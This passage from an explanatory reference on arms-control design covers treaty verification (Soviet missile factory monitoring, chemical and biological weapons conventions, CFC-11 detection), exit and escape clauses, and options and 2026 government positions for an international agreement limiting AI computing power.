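Another objection concerns motives. Weisiger's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (2024) argues that we need to know why enemies negotiate at all before we ask how to enforce an agreement. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that governments have sought advantage as well as stability, and Cameron's *What History Can Teach* (2020) finds that the superpowers used arms control to protect their joint dominance. Coe and Vaynman answer that even a state set on superiority would like to achieve it cheaply. But a state that hopes to outspend its rival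 may want the arms race to be expensive. Their theory therefore explains why willing governments fail to agree more convincingly than it explains which governments are willing.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspection exposed no secrets, a deal would be possible however slowly the other side could respond to cheating, because perfect inspection would leave that side no worse off than it would be without a deal. This assumes that the other side can respond just as fast with a deal as without one. A state that has closed its own weapons factories under an agreement may need years to reopen them, so a negotiator still has to ask the fifth question.

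### Watching the factory gate

American and Soviet negotiators found ways to ease the conflict. A proposed missile freeze failed in 1964, but a similar agreement succeeded in 1972, and Coe and Vaynman credit the improvement in satellites between those years. With satellites, neither side had to admit inspectors. The two governments also gave satellite surveillance legal protection. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari found ten treaty clauses against interfering with such surveillance and seven against hiding things from it, all in agreements between two parties.

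Satellites could not do the same for medium-range missiles, whose launchers could move at night. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and industrial processes. From 1986 the Americans worked on a narrower plan, with permanent monitoring of one missile factory on each side. They knew this would let the Soviet Union hide some violations. Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals were resisting inspection mainly to conceal waste and incompetence.

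For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what came out of its gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Votkinsk was still making a long-range missile that the treaty allowed, so the American inspectors used a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted one.

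Negotiators used similar methods in other nuclear agreements. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists several:

- Hosts escorted inspectors throughout their visit.
- Monitors at the perimeter could not enter the factory.
- Video cameras did not send live pictures abroad.
- Soft covers hid the parts of a missile that carry its warheads, so that inspectors could count the shapes without seeing the design.

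Each side also worried about the other's inspection equipment. New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range weapons that expired in February 2026, required inspectors to send copies of their equipment 30 days ahead, according to *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024). The host could spend eight hours examining the equipment and taking parts of it apart, and kept it in storage between visits.

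These methods worked partly because negotiators chose to limit things that were easy to count. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) points out that the treaties concentrated on missiles and bombers, which are relatively visible, because checking warheads would have exposed their design. The medium-range missile treaty did not provide for monitoring warheads, so each side could keep the warheads from missiles it destroyed. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes direct inspection of warheads as a long-standing problem that physicists are still trying to solve.

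### Two bans, one with inspectors

The biological and chemical weapons conventions are the most closely matched pair of treaties in arms control. Each bans a whole class of weapon, has nearly every state as a member, and covers materials that also have civilian uses. Under the chemical convention, members declare relevant plants, and about 100 inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit them. *The BWC Protocol* (Ward 2004) describes the biological convention as self-policing. A government that suspects another can consult that government or ask the UN Security Council to investigate.

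In 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol that would add declarations and visits. The United States rejected it on 25 July 2001. *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would Not Achieve its Objectives* (International Information Programs, 2001) reproduces the speech by the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, who argued that the chemical model did not fit biology. The ingredients of chemical weapons are toxic and corrosive, so a limited number of plants make them, using equipment that inspectors can recognise. But almost any sizeable biological facility could work on weapons, and the United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands. Mahley said that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not give accurate information, and that the proposed inspections would endanger commercial secrets and research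 on defence against germ warfare.

Inspection figures give his argument some support. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 checks a year at some 1,300 nuclear facilities. The same number of checks spread over 10,000 biological sites would reach each one about once every three years. Biological equipment can also have both peaceful and military uses. Daley gives the example of a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or weapons. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies how such dual uses affect the prospects for arms control.

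Mahley's argument does not settle who was to blame for the protocol's failure. Whitehair and Brugger, in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, cite an official close to the talks who said that the United States was the only country not supporting the text. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy in the Clinton White House, wrote that Clinton's administration would have "embraced" it. Ward thinks the talks would have failed anyway. Russia wanted investigations to require authorisation from the Security Council, where it has a veto, and wanted to exclude evidence from defectors. Iran and others wanted to abolish the Australia Group's export controls. Because the talks worked by consensus, any of these countries could have blocked the result later. But the United States rejected the text first, so nobody can know whether they would have.

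That December the United States proposed ending the talks for good, Brugger reports in *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End*. Members are now discussing verification again. After their August 2026 session, they had five negotiating days left to finish recommendations for a 2027 conference, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

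Both conventions have had serious violations. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a secret Soviet weapons facility at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and President Yeltsin admitted only thirteen years later that there had been a weapons programme. Ward notes that Russian delegates repeated the meat explanation during the protocol talks. The State Department has continued to raise concerns about Russia's compliance with both conventions, according to the Congressional Research Service (2023).

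Under the chemical convention, inspectors have watched members destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes. The next year its forces dropped chlorine on towns, and in 2017 they used sarin again. The OPCW formally blamed them in 2020 and suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. It restored those rights in July 2026, after the fall of Bashar al-Assad (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026). In August, OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Assad's government had never declared (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026).

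The world knew Syria was cheating while it was going on, but responded slowly and weakly. Members never used their right to demand a surprise "challenge" inspection there. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that governments tend not to invoke this right against a violator backed by a great power, and Russia backed Syria. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, similarly complains that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations for fear of damaging the negotiating process.

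The chemical convention has the better record, because governments know that its members destroyed very large stockpiles and have no comparable knowledge about biological weapons. It is harder to say how much inspection contributed to the difference. Biology is harder to inspect and easier to cheat in, so the two conventions would probably have fared differently even with identical rules. The small number of proven violations of the biological convention since 1992 is weak evidence of restraint, because nobody has been well placed to detect violations.

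### The gas that nobody reported making

The Montreal Protocol relies on governments to report each year how much of each controlled chemical they have produced, imported and exported. No international inspectors visit the factories. But most CFCs eventually escape into the air, where they stay for decades and scientists in any country can measure them.

By 2010 all parties were supposed to have stopped making CFC-11, a gas once used in insulating foam, and reported production had been close to zero since 2006. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that the amount of CFC-11 in the air had fallen only about half as fast after 2012 as before. They estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year (give or take 5,000), or 25%. Leaks from old refrigerators and buildings could not explain the rise, so somebody was probably making CFC-11 again.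 A growing difference in concentration between the two hemispheres suggested that the source was in the north.

Two months later the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese companies had told its investigators that they used CFC-11 to make foam. In 2019 a team led by Matthew Rigby combined measurements from South Korea and Japan with models of the wind, and traced an increase of about 7,000 tonnes a year to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. China inspected foam factories, shut down illegal production and promised better monitoring. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, back to roughly their level before the rise.

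Here detection led to a remedy within about a year, far faster than in Syria. The government responsible had little reason to defend a few illegal foam makers, whereas Assad was using his chemical weapons to win a war. Noticing the problem had taken more than five years. The parties could tolerate that delay because the ozone layer changes slowly, but it would make an agreement on missiles worthless.

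The system also had gaps. CFC-11 carried no signature identifying its maker, so scientists had to infer its origin from the wind. The Asian stations happened to be downwind of the right provinces, but large parts of the world have no station close enough to locate a source, and nobody has fully accounted for the rest of the increase. *From Particles to Policy* (Yahav, Spector and colleagues, 2026) cites the Montreal Protocol as a precedent for basing cooperation on shared measurements. It suggests that any future scheme to cool the planet with reflective particles put a chemical signature in each batch, so that a sample would identify its maker. Three of the paper's four authors work for a company developing such particles.

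### What the databases count

Wan and colleagues sorted the Alva Myrdal Centre's 128 arms-control agreements by how the parties check compliance. In the strongest group, somebody verifies what states do. In weaker groups, states report on themselves or can only consult one another. The largest group, nearly 40% of the agreements, has no oversight. Governments concluded 17 agreements with verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s.

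States can sometimes check compliance with an agreement even if it has no oversight. The 1922 naval treaty had no provision for inspection because none of the parties needed it, so the figure of 40% probably overstates how often states are unable to tell whether others are complying. The top group is also loosely defined. Wan and colleagues describe it as independent inspection, but their examples include the strategic arms talks of the 1970s, which relied on each side's own satellites. The halt after the 1990s is harder to dismiss, although a count of new agreements does not show how many older ones were still working.

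*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, gives 31 agreements a verification score from 0 to 100. The score combines how many verification methods an agreement uses, how deep inspectors' access goes, whether inspections are automatic, how much of a weapon's life they cover, whether the inspectors are independent, and whether the agreement provides for surveillance from outside. The first four factors count for more than the last two.

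| Agreement | Verification score |
|---|---|
| START I (US and Soviet long-range weapons, 1991) | 58.69 |
| New START (2010) | 56.84 |
| Medium-range missile treaty (1987) | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | 48.82 |
| Open Skies (observation flights, 1992) | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty (1959) | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty (1971) | 13.82 |

Agreements on more dangerous weapons score about 14 points higher on average, but with many exceptions. *Trust but Quantify* attributes the highest scores to "political symmetry", meaning that both sides had the same reason and ability to demand inspections. This fits the three missile treaties but not the Iran deal, which put inspectors in Iran but not in the countries it negotiated with.

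Small differences between the scores cannot be trusted. The biological convention ranks slightly above the Antarctic Treaty, even though the convention has no formal means of verification and the Antarctic Treaty lets observers from its leading members go anywhere on the continent at any time. The large gap between the missile treaties and the rest is believable.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues used the same database to study who carries out inspections. In agreements between two states, the parties inspect each other 95% of the time. In larger agreements, international bodies carry out the inspections in 47% of cases, and they use remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as national inspectors do. An international body can also ease the conflict between transparency and security if it tells the other members only whether a state is complying. Iraq's experience with the CIA shows why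 a state may doubt that the body will keep everything else it learns confidential.

### Whether inspection needs trust

Wan and colleagues explain the burst of verified agreements by saying that verification requires "mutual trust at a moment of high mutual vulnerability". Later in the article, they find that the most durable systems arose between adversaries who had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way of discovering it, which sounds more like distrust.

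The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to the medium-range missile treaty despite distrusting each other. According to Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), President Reagan's advisers were still arguing on 10 September 1987 over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. The Soviets doubted Reagan, who had called their country an evil empire. The two governments signed three months later, and Vaynman thinks their doubts probably helped. The Iran deal is a similar case, with the fourth-highest score in the table even though the United States and Iran had not had diplomatic relations for 35 years.

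Vaynman's explanation is that inspection is worthwhile only when a government is unsure about its rival. A government that is certain its rival will cheat will not sign, and one that is certain its rival is honest does not need inspectors. In the arms-race example from the start of this reference, inspection cut the loss from a rival's secret arming from 10 to 1. Suppose it also brings a loss of 0.2 in money and exposed secrets. A government will then arm if it puts the chance that its rival is honest below 60%, accept a limit with inspections between 60% and about 98%, and prefer a limit without them above that. A political upheaval in the rival's capital can raise a hostile government's estimate from 30% to 65%, which makes an agreement with inspections possible.

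The timing of the 1990s agreements fits both explanations, since the collapse of the Soviet Union made relations friendlier and the future less certain. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, argue that states can reach agreements in tense times as well as good ones, and the cases of 1987 and 2015 show that mutual trust is not a requirement. But a government that lets inspectors in seems to need a narrower kind of trust, that the other side will not use what they learn to attack it, which Saddam Hussein had good reason to doubt.

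## Providing ways to leave, pause and save face

A government that catches a rival cheating will usually want to stop following the rules too. A government may also want to leave because it fears a war, because the rules have become too expensive, or because voters have elected someone who always opposed the treaty. Four devices can help a government in these situations, and people often confuse them.

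| Device | What it does | Who has to act | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal clause | Ends one party's membership | The party that leaves | Kyoto Protocol: after three years a party could give notice, and it left a year later |
| Escape clause | Relaxes one obligation for a time | The party in difficulty | 1947 trade agreement (GATT): a country could restore a trade barrier if imports seriously injured its producers |
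| Expiry date | Ends the treaty for everyone | Nobody, unless the parties want to continue | New START: ten years, with a possible extension of up to five |
| Face-saving formula | Lets a leader retreat from a stated position | Both sides, in what they announce and what they keep quiet | Cuban missile crisis: the United States secretly agreed to remove missiles from Turkey |

In *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020) distinguish the first three devices by whether they free one party or all, and for how long. A treaty with a withdrawal clause continues until a party decides to leave, whereas one with an expiry date ends unless the parties agree to keep it. The Washington Naval Treaty combined the two, since notice from any one power ended the limits for all five. Japan could therefore end the treaty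 by itself.

Most agreements have a withdrawal clause, an escape clause or an expiry date. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, found withdrawal clauses in 70% of a random sample of 234 agreements and escape clauses in 19%. Only 13 agreements had none of the three. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of the same book, reports that over 80% of the economic agreements had an expiry date, compared with just over half of the environmental ones.

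### When a treaty has no exit clause

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* sets rules for leaving a treaty, including one with no exit clause. Under Article 54, a party can leave on the treaty's own terms, or at any time if every other party consents. Under Article 56, a party can leave a treaty with no exit clause without that consent only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. In 1997 North Korea tried to leave the main United Nations treaty on civil and political rights, which has no exit clause. The UN took the view that North Korea would need the consent of all the other parties, and North Korea is still a party.

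Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a party invoke a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what the party still has to do. Courts apply this strictly. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's argument that the fall of communism and new knowledge about the environment justified ending a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams on the Danube.

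A state that leaves a treaty must still follow customary law, the rules that bind states through general practice, as Helfer (2019) points out in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*. Many investment treaties also keep protecting existing investments for ten to twenty years after a party leaves. Negotiators of other treaties could use the same method to stop a party from leaving once it has collected the benefits of joining.

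### The argument over easy exit

Suppose a treaty has an 80% chance of being worth 6 to a country and a 20% chance of turning out badly, perhaps because a neighbour that never joined starts to arm. If the country could never leave, it would lose 30 in the bad case. The treaty would be worth 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 30, or −1.2, and the country would refuse to join. If it could leave on a year's notice and lose only 5, the treaty would be worth 3.8, and it would join.

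Its partners have reason to dislike the same clause. Suppose one of them would have to spend 10 to convert its factories and would gain 4 for every year the treaty lasts. If the first country has an even chance of leaving each year, the treaty will last two years on average and the partner will gain only 8, so it will keep its old factories in reserve. A five-year notice period might reassure the partner, but if that raised the first country's loss in the bad case to 25, the treaty would be worth −0.2 to that country, which would refuse again.

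Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* describes this conflict as the main difficulty in designing exit terms. Easy terms may also let members accept deeper commitments, while strict terms may lead governments that cannot leave to break the rules.

Weaker states may value an exit most. In *Insuring the weak*, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans found that among international organizations founded between 1945 and 2014, exit clauses were more common in those that decide by majority or weighted vote than in those that need unanimity. A state that others can outvote wants protection against later decisions. In their model, stronger members hold back because they know weaker ones could leave, so an exit clause can affect an organization even if nobody uses it. This is plausible, but it means that an absence of withdrawals doesn't show whether the clause had any effect.

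The evidence on whether easy exit attracts members is mixed. Of the 619 environmental agreements that Peacock and colleagues examined, about a third require exactly twelve months' notice, just over a quarter require less, and only about 2% require more. Most of the others set no notice period. Compared with agreements requiring exactly twelve months' notice, the odds that a state would sign between 2004 and 2014 were about ten times higher for agreements requiring more notice and about one-sixth as high for those requiring less. States seem to have cared more about stopping others from leaving suddenly than about their own freedom to leave.

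But between 1994 and 2004 long notice periods had the opposite effect. Since 2% of 619 is only about a dozen agreements, a few popular treaties could have produced either result. The same analysis also found that flexibility within the treaty, such as the right to opt out of particular provisions, made signing more likely. Each step up a three-point scale of this flexibility roughly doubled the odds. None of this tests the other half of the argument, that governments accept deeper terms when they can leave.

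### What predicts strict exit terms

Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, analysed the exit terms of 86 agreements. Helfer reports that they began with a random sample of 142 treaties, 60% of which had an exit clause, so the 86 are presumably the treaties with a clause. Human rights agreements almost always had one, while more than half of the security agreements did not. The notice period was usually twelve or six months, and most clauses let a party leave without giving a reason. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* uses the study to choose a notice period for its own proposal, and reports that four months would rank at the 28th percentile.

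Koremenos and Nau found that two kinds of difficulty predict stricter terms:

- Where the problem is malign, notice periods tend to be longer. Notice gives the others time to respond, so a sudden exit gains less.
- Where governments want to bind themselves or their successors against later temptation, treaties tend to have a longer waiting period before anyone may give notice. A newly elected opponent then cannot undo the commitment at once.

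Notice works by adding to the response window. Suppose a country can lawfully do most of the work on a weapon while it is still a member, and needs only one more month after it leaves. If its rival needs five months to respond, three months' notice is too short, because the weapon will be ready after four. Six months' notice gives the rival seven. (This assumes that the country keeps to the rules during its notice period, which the others would have to check.)

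Major arms-control treaties do not fit the first pattern well. A sudden exit is most dangerous there, yet the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and New START require only three months' notice, while Kyoto and the Paris Agreement require a year. Perhaps governments refuse to bind themselves for long when their survival may be at stake. Many of these arms-control treaties require a withdrawing party to explain which "extraordinary events" have put its "supreme interests" in danger, but the party generally judges for itself whether events have done so.

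The study is also a limited guide to design because most of the sampled treaties have only two parties, and it examines which terms negotiators chose, not whether strict terms kept states from leaving. Negotiators may have chosen some terms out of habit. Peacock and colleagues found that a state that had signed four agreements with a particular notice period had about twice the odds of signing another with the same period as a state that had signed one.

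A notice period can also give a country time to change its mind. South Africa gave notice in 2016 that it would leave the International Criminal Court. Its High Court ruled that the government had needed parliament's approval first, and the government revoked the notice before it took effect. Gambia revoked a similar notice after a change of president.

### Pausing one obligation

An escape clause suits a government that has a temporary problem but still accepts the treaty itself. Under Article XIX of the GATT, a country could suspend a trade concession if "unforeseen developments" led to imports that seriously injured its producers. If it did not compensate the exporting countries, they could withdraw concessions of similar value. Governments used the clause 150 times between 1950 and 1994. In theory the compensation discouraged abuse, but Helfer reports that governments gradually stopped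 relying on compensation and instead required a country to prove that it met the conditions for using the clause. Other countries successfully challenged the emergency steel tariffs that the United States imposed in 2002, and the United States lifted them the next year.

Arms control treaties have had escape clauses too. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 let a party exceed its limits if new ships built by a country not bound by them endangered its security. The other parties could then build in proportion. Britain could therefore accept limits even though France and Italy had not. The Montreal Protocol let its members approve small amounts of CFCs for essential uses such as asthma inhalers, and no party has ever left it. The exemptions contributed little to that record, since most members had little reason to leave anyway, but they removed one possible reason.

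The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran gave the governments that had lifted sanctions a way out. If one of them reported serious non-compliance, the old sanctions would return unless the UN Security Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so governments friendly to Iran could not stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025.

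Abuse of escape clauses seems to depend heavily on who can hold a government to account at home. Several human rights treaties let states suspend certain rights in an emergency. Two studies that Helfer reviews found that stable democracies with strong courts use these clauses most and usually disclose what they have suspended, while autocracies violate more rights during declared emergencies. A negotiator should therefore ask who in each decisive country would check whether a claimed emergency is real, and whether the treaty's own bodies could check if nobody there can.

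### What leaving cost

States occasionally leave treaties. Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals from the 5,416 multilateral agreements that governments registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004, all from just 191 of those agreements. Many of these withdrawals were friendly, because states left an old treaty when they joined its replacement. The famous exits are therefore unrepresentative of exits in general, but they are the most relevant to a treaty with powerful opponents.

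| Exit | How it happened | Main cost to those who left or let it lapse |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (2002) | Six months' notice | Russia abandoned a ban on multiple-warhead missiles and developed weapons to evade American defences |
| North Korea, Non-Proliferation Treaty (2003) | Claimed to leave at one day's notice | Isolation and, after its nuclear tests, UN sanctions |
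| Canada, Kyoto Protocol (2012) | One year's notice | Criticism |
| United States, medium-range missile treaty (2019) | Six months' notice | Russia no longer had to hide its forbidden missiles |
| United States, Paris Agreement (2020 and 2026) | One year's notice | Criticism; it rejoined in 2021 without penalty |
| Five European countries, mine ban (2025–2026) | Six months' notice | Criticism, and the price of new mines |
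| United States and Russia, New START (2026) | Expired | Each lost the limits on the other's long-range weapons |

When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, it argued that the treaty prevented it from defending itself against terrorists and hostile smaller states. The withdrawal seemed to do little damage at first. Russia renounced an earlier agreement against putting several warheads on one land-based missile, but that agreement had never entered into force, and the two countries had just signed a new treaty on reducing warheads. But in 2018 President Putin unveiled several new nuclear weapons and presented them as a response to the American withdrawal, though Russia might have built some of them anyway.

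In 1993 North Korea first gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice a day before it would have taken effect. The next year the United States promised it reactors and fuel oil in return for a freeze on its nuclear programme. When North Korea revived its notice in 2003, it claimed that only the one remaining day had to pass. Many members do not accept that it has lawfully left. The sanctions came after it tested a bomb in 2006, and a country that tested while still a member would probably have faced them too. Iran has also threatened to leave, to try to stop Britain, France and Germany from restoring sanctions, but this failed, according to a workshop paper from EUNPDC, a European non-proliferation network.

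Critics of easy withdrawal fear exits like Canada's from the Kyoto Protocol. Canada was far from meeting its target, and its environment minister said compliance would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. Canada gave notice in December 2011 and left a year later, about two weeks before the period for meeting the target ended. If it had stayed, it would have had to make up the shortfall plus another 30% of it in the next period.

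The Paris Agreement's waiting period made a difference. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but the agreement did not allow notice until November 2019, so the exit took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after he lost an election. His successor rejoined within four months. The delay kept the United States in the agreement on paper but did not make Trump's administration cut emissions. He could also have left sooner by quitting the agreement's parent climate convention, according to sources collected in Helfer's 2019 lecture. When Trump returned to office in 2025, the waiting period was over and he needed to give only a year's notice.

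A withdrawal clause does not prevent cheating when a government would rather have its rival stay bound. Putin had complained about the medium-range missile treaty since 2007, and Russia could have left it lawfully, but leaving would have freed the United States as well and brought Russia the blame. Russia secretly built a forbidden missile instead. The United States withdrew in 2019 with its allies' support and tested a missile of the banned type within weeks. Russia fired a new medium-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in 2024.

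The mine ban's strict exit rule may keep mines out of some wars, but it may also have hastened some countries' departure from the treaty. A country that is at war when its six months' notice runs out remains bound until the war ends. Ukraine therefore cannot lawfully leave, which is why it claims to have "suspended" the treaty. A country that fears an invasion has to leave while it is still at peace, and five of Russia's neighbours or near neighbours did so within about two months. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear state has joined, has a similar rule with twelve months' notice.

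New START expired in February 2026 without either country having withdrawn. The United States and Russia had extended it for five years in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, though the treaty had no clause that allowed this. In 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the two governments signed no agreement. When New START's predecessor expired in 2009, the United States lost its inspections in Russia for more than a year, until New START took effect.

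Expiry dates can still be worth having. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) treats them as insurance for states that cannot predict how much they will benefit from an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted the Non-Proliferation Treaty to last indefinitely, but countries without nuclear weapons would not commit to that, so they all settled on 25 years. The expiry date got the treaty started, but the members made it permanent in 1995 only because they still wanted it.

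In these cases the law imposed almost no penalty on the country that left. The greatest harm to it came from rivals, who became free to do what the treaty had forbidden. Arms-control treaties therefore have some built-in protection against withdrawal. A climate treaty has very little, because the remaining members would hurt themselves by polluting more in response.

### The missiles in Turkey

The clearest face-saving bargain ended the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, publicly offered to remove Soviet missiles from Cuba if the United States removed its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey. President Kennedy did not think the fifteen Jupiters were worth a war, since they were obsolete and missiles on submarines could replace them. But he could not be seen to trade away an ally's defences under threat.

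That evening his brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the Jupiters would be gone in four or five months, but that this could not be part of any public agreement. In public, the president promised only not to invade Cuba. Khrushchev accepted the next day and could tell his people that he had saved Cuba. When Dobrynin later brought a letter that put the bargain in writing, Robert Kennedy handed it back. The last Jupiters left Turkey in April 1963, and President Kennedy's former aide Theodore Sorensen confirmed in 1989 that the deal had been explicit.

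The secrecy hurt Khrushchev most. He could not claim credit for getting the American missiles out of Turkey, and the colleagues who removed him from power two years later counted Cuba among his failures. The secrecy also misled Americans, who believed for decades that Kennedy had won by standing firm.

A standing treaty lacks most of what made this bargain work. Two leaders made a single exchange, completed it within months, and could each see that the other had kept his word. American aircraft photographed the Soviet missiles on the decks of departing ships. A treaty may have to last for decades and bind governments that never heard of a private promise. Legislatures want to know what they are ratifying, and the United Nations Charter requires members to register their treaties for publication. With dozens of parties, a secret side deal would probably leak, and those left out would have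 good reason to distrust the others.

Keeping a concession separate from the main agreement does seem to carry over, and it can be done openly. In 1987 the Soviet Union wanted the medium-range missile treaty to cover 72 West German missiles, but the United States refused to negotiate about an ally's weapons. Chancellor Helmut Kohl then announced that West Germany would decide on its own to scrap them once the superpowers had destroyed theirs. The Soviet Union got the result it wanted without any mention of the German missiles in the treaty.

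The Antarctic Treaty contains a face-saving formula. Seven countries claim parts of the continent, and some of the claims overlap. Under Article IV, a country that joins the treaty neither gives up its own claim nor recognises anyone else's, and nothing it does while the treaty is in force can strengthen its claim, so no government had to tell its voters that it had surrendered territory. The formula has lasted for more than sixty years, though it has not been tested by a discovery that made the land worth fighting over.

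There is very little systematic evidence on face-saving. The case for face-saving formulas in treaties rests on a handful of successes, and the most famous of them was not a treaty. Koremenos could count withdrawal clauses because governments publish them, but nobody can draw a random sample of secret bargains. Historians know only of the ones that somebody revealed, and a formula that failed to rescue a negotiation is easy to forget. The political scientist Michael Tomz found in survey experiments that people think less of a leader who makes a threat and then backs down, which gives leaders a reason to want a way to save face. But his surveys described military crises and did not test whether a face-saving formula helps a treaty to be signed or to last.

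## Threat, decisive parties and cost in an agreement on computing

A treaty on computing power could limit any of three quantities:

- Training runs. Nobody may use more than a set amount of computation to train one model.
- Chip stocks. Each country may own, or add, only so many AI chips.
- Data centres. Each country may build only so many, or supply them with only so much electricity.

A cap on training runs restricts the few laboratories that build the largest models, and everyone else can go on using existing models. A cap on chip stocks also restricts how widely firms can use existing models, so it would burden cloud companies and their customers as well. A cap on data centres works slowly, because the old ones keep running. It also loosens over time if the parties set it in megawatts, since each generation of chips does more work with the same electricity.

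Most published proposals would limit training runs. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed them and found thresholds that differ by a factor of 10,000. The thresholds are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The last column of the table assumes Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, running at 40% of its top speed.

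| Training computation (FLOP) | Who starts regulating there | Chips needed for a one-month run |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty | 1 |
| 10²³ | Bilge's draft treaty | 100 |
| 10²⁴ | Trager and colleagues' proposal | 1,000 |
| 10²⁵ | The campaign group PauseAI; existing European Union law | 10,000 |
| 10²⁶ | President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked; a vetoed Californian bill | 100,000 |

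Exceeding the threshold has different consequences in each case. Biden's order only required developers to report their work, whereas Bilge would move models above 10²³ FLOP into a joint international laboratory and ban those above 2.5 × 10²⁵. The threshold also determines which countries must agree. Only a handful can assemble 100,000 advanced chips, but a limit at 10²¹ FLOP would have to bind every country with a university.

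### Three governments with different fears

The British government has come closest to naming the danger that a limit on computing is meant to prevent. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned of a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI improves itself without human direction (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that his government's AI Security Institute had told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.

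Burnham wants the G20, a forum of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

1. People can tell when AI is going wrong and can step in.
2. Developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

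None of the four restricts training, chips or data centres, so a laboratory could honour them all while doubling its computing power every year. Britain is also a pusher with little of the world's computing power to withhold, and the environmental evidence suggests that pushers achieve most where they have leverage over the laggards.

China's president, Xi Jinping, also speaks of human control, but Chinese statements put more weight on what people might do with AI. According to China's account of his September talks in Washington, he proposed that the two countries jointly prevent its "misuse and abuse" (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that President Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead (*US-China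 AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, did warn on CNBC of "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers are using in cyberattacks, and he called the American lead the best defence against them.

The two governments have still agreed on a few things. At the September summit they promised a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) counted this among the modest results of a meeting without major breakthroughs. The governments also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Bessent expected it to cover how to test advanced models before release.

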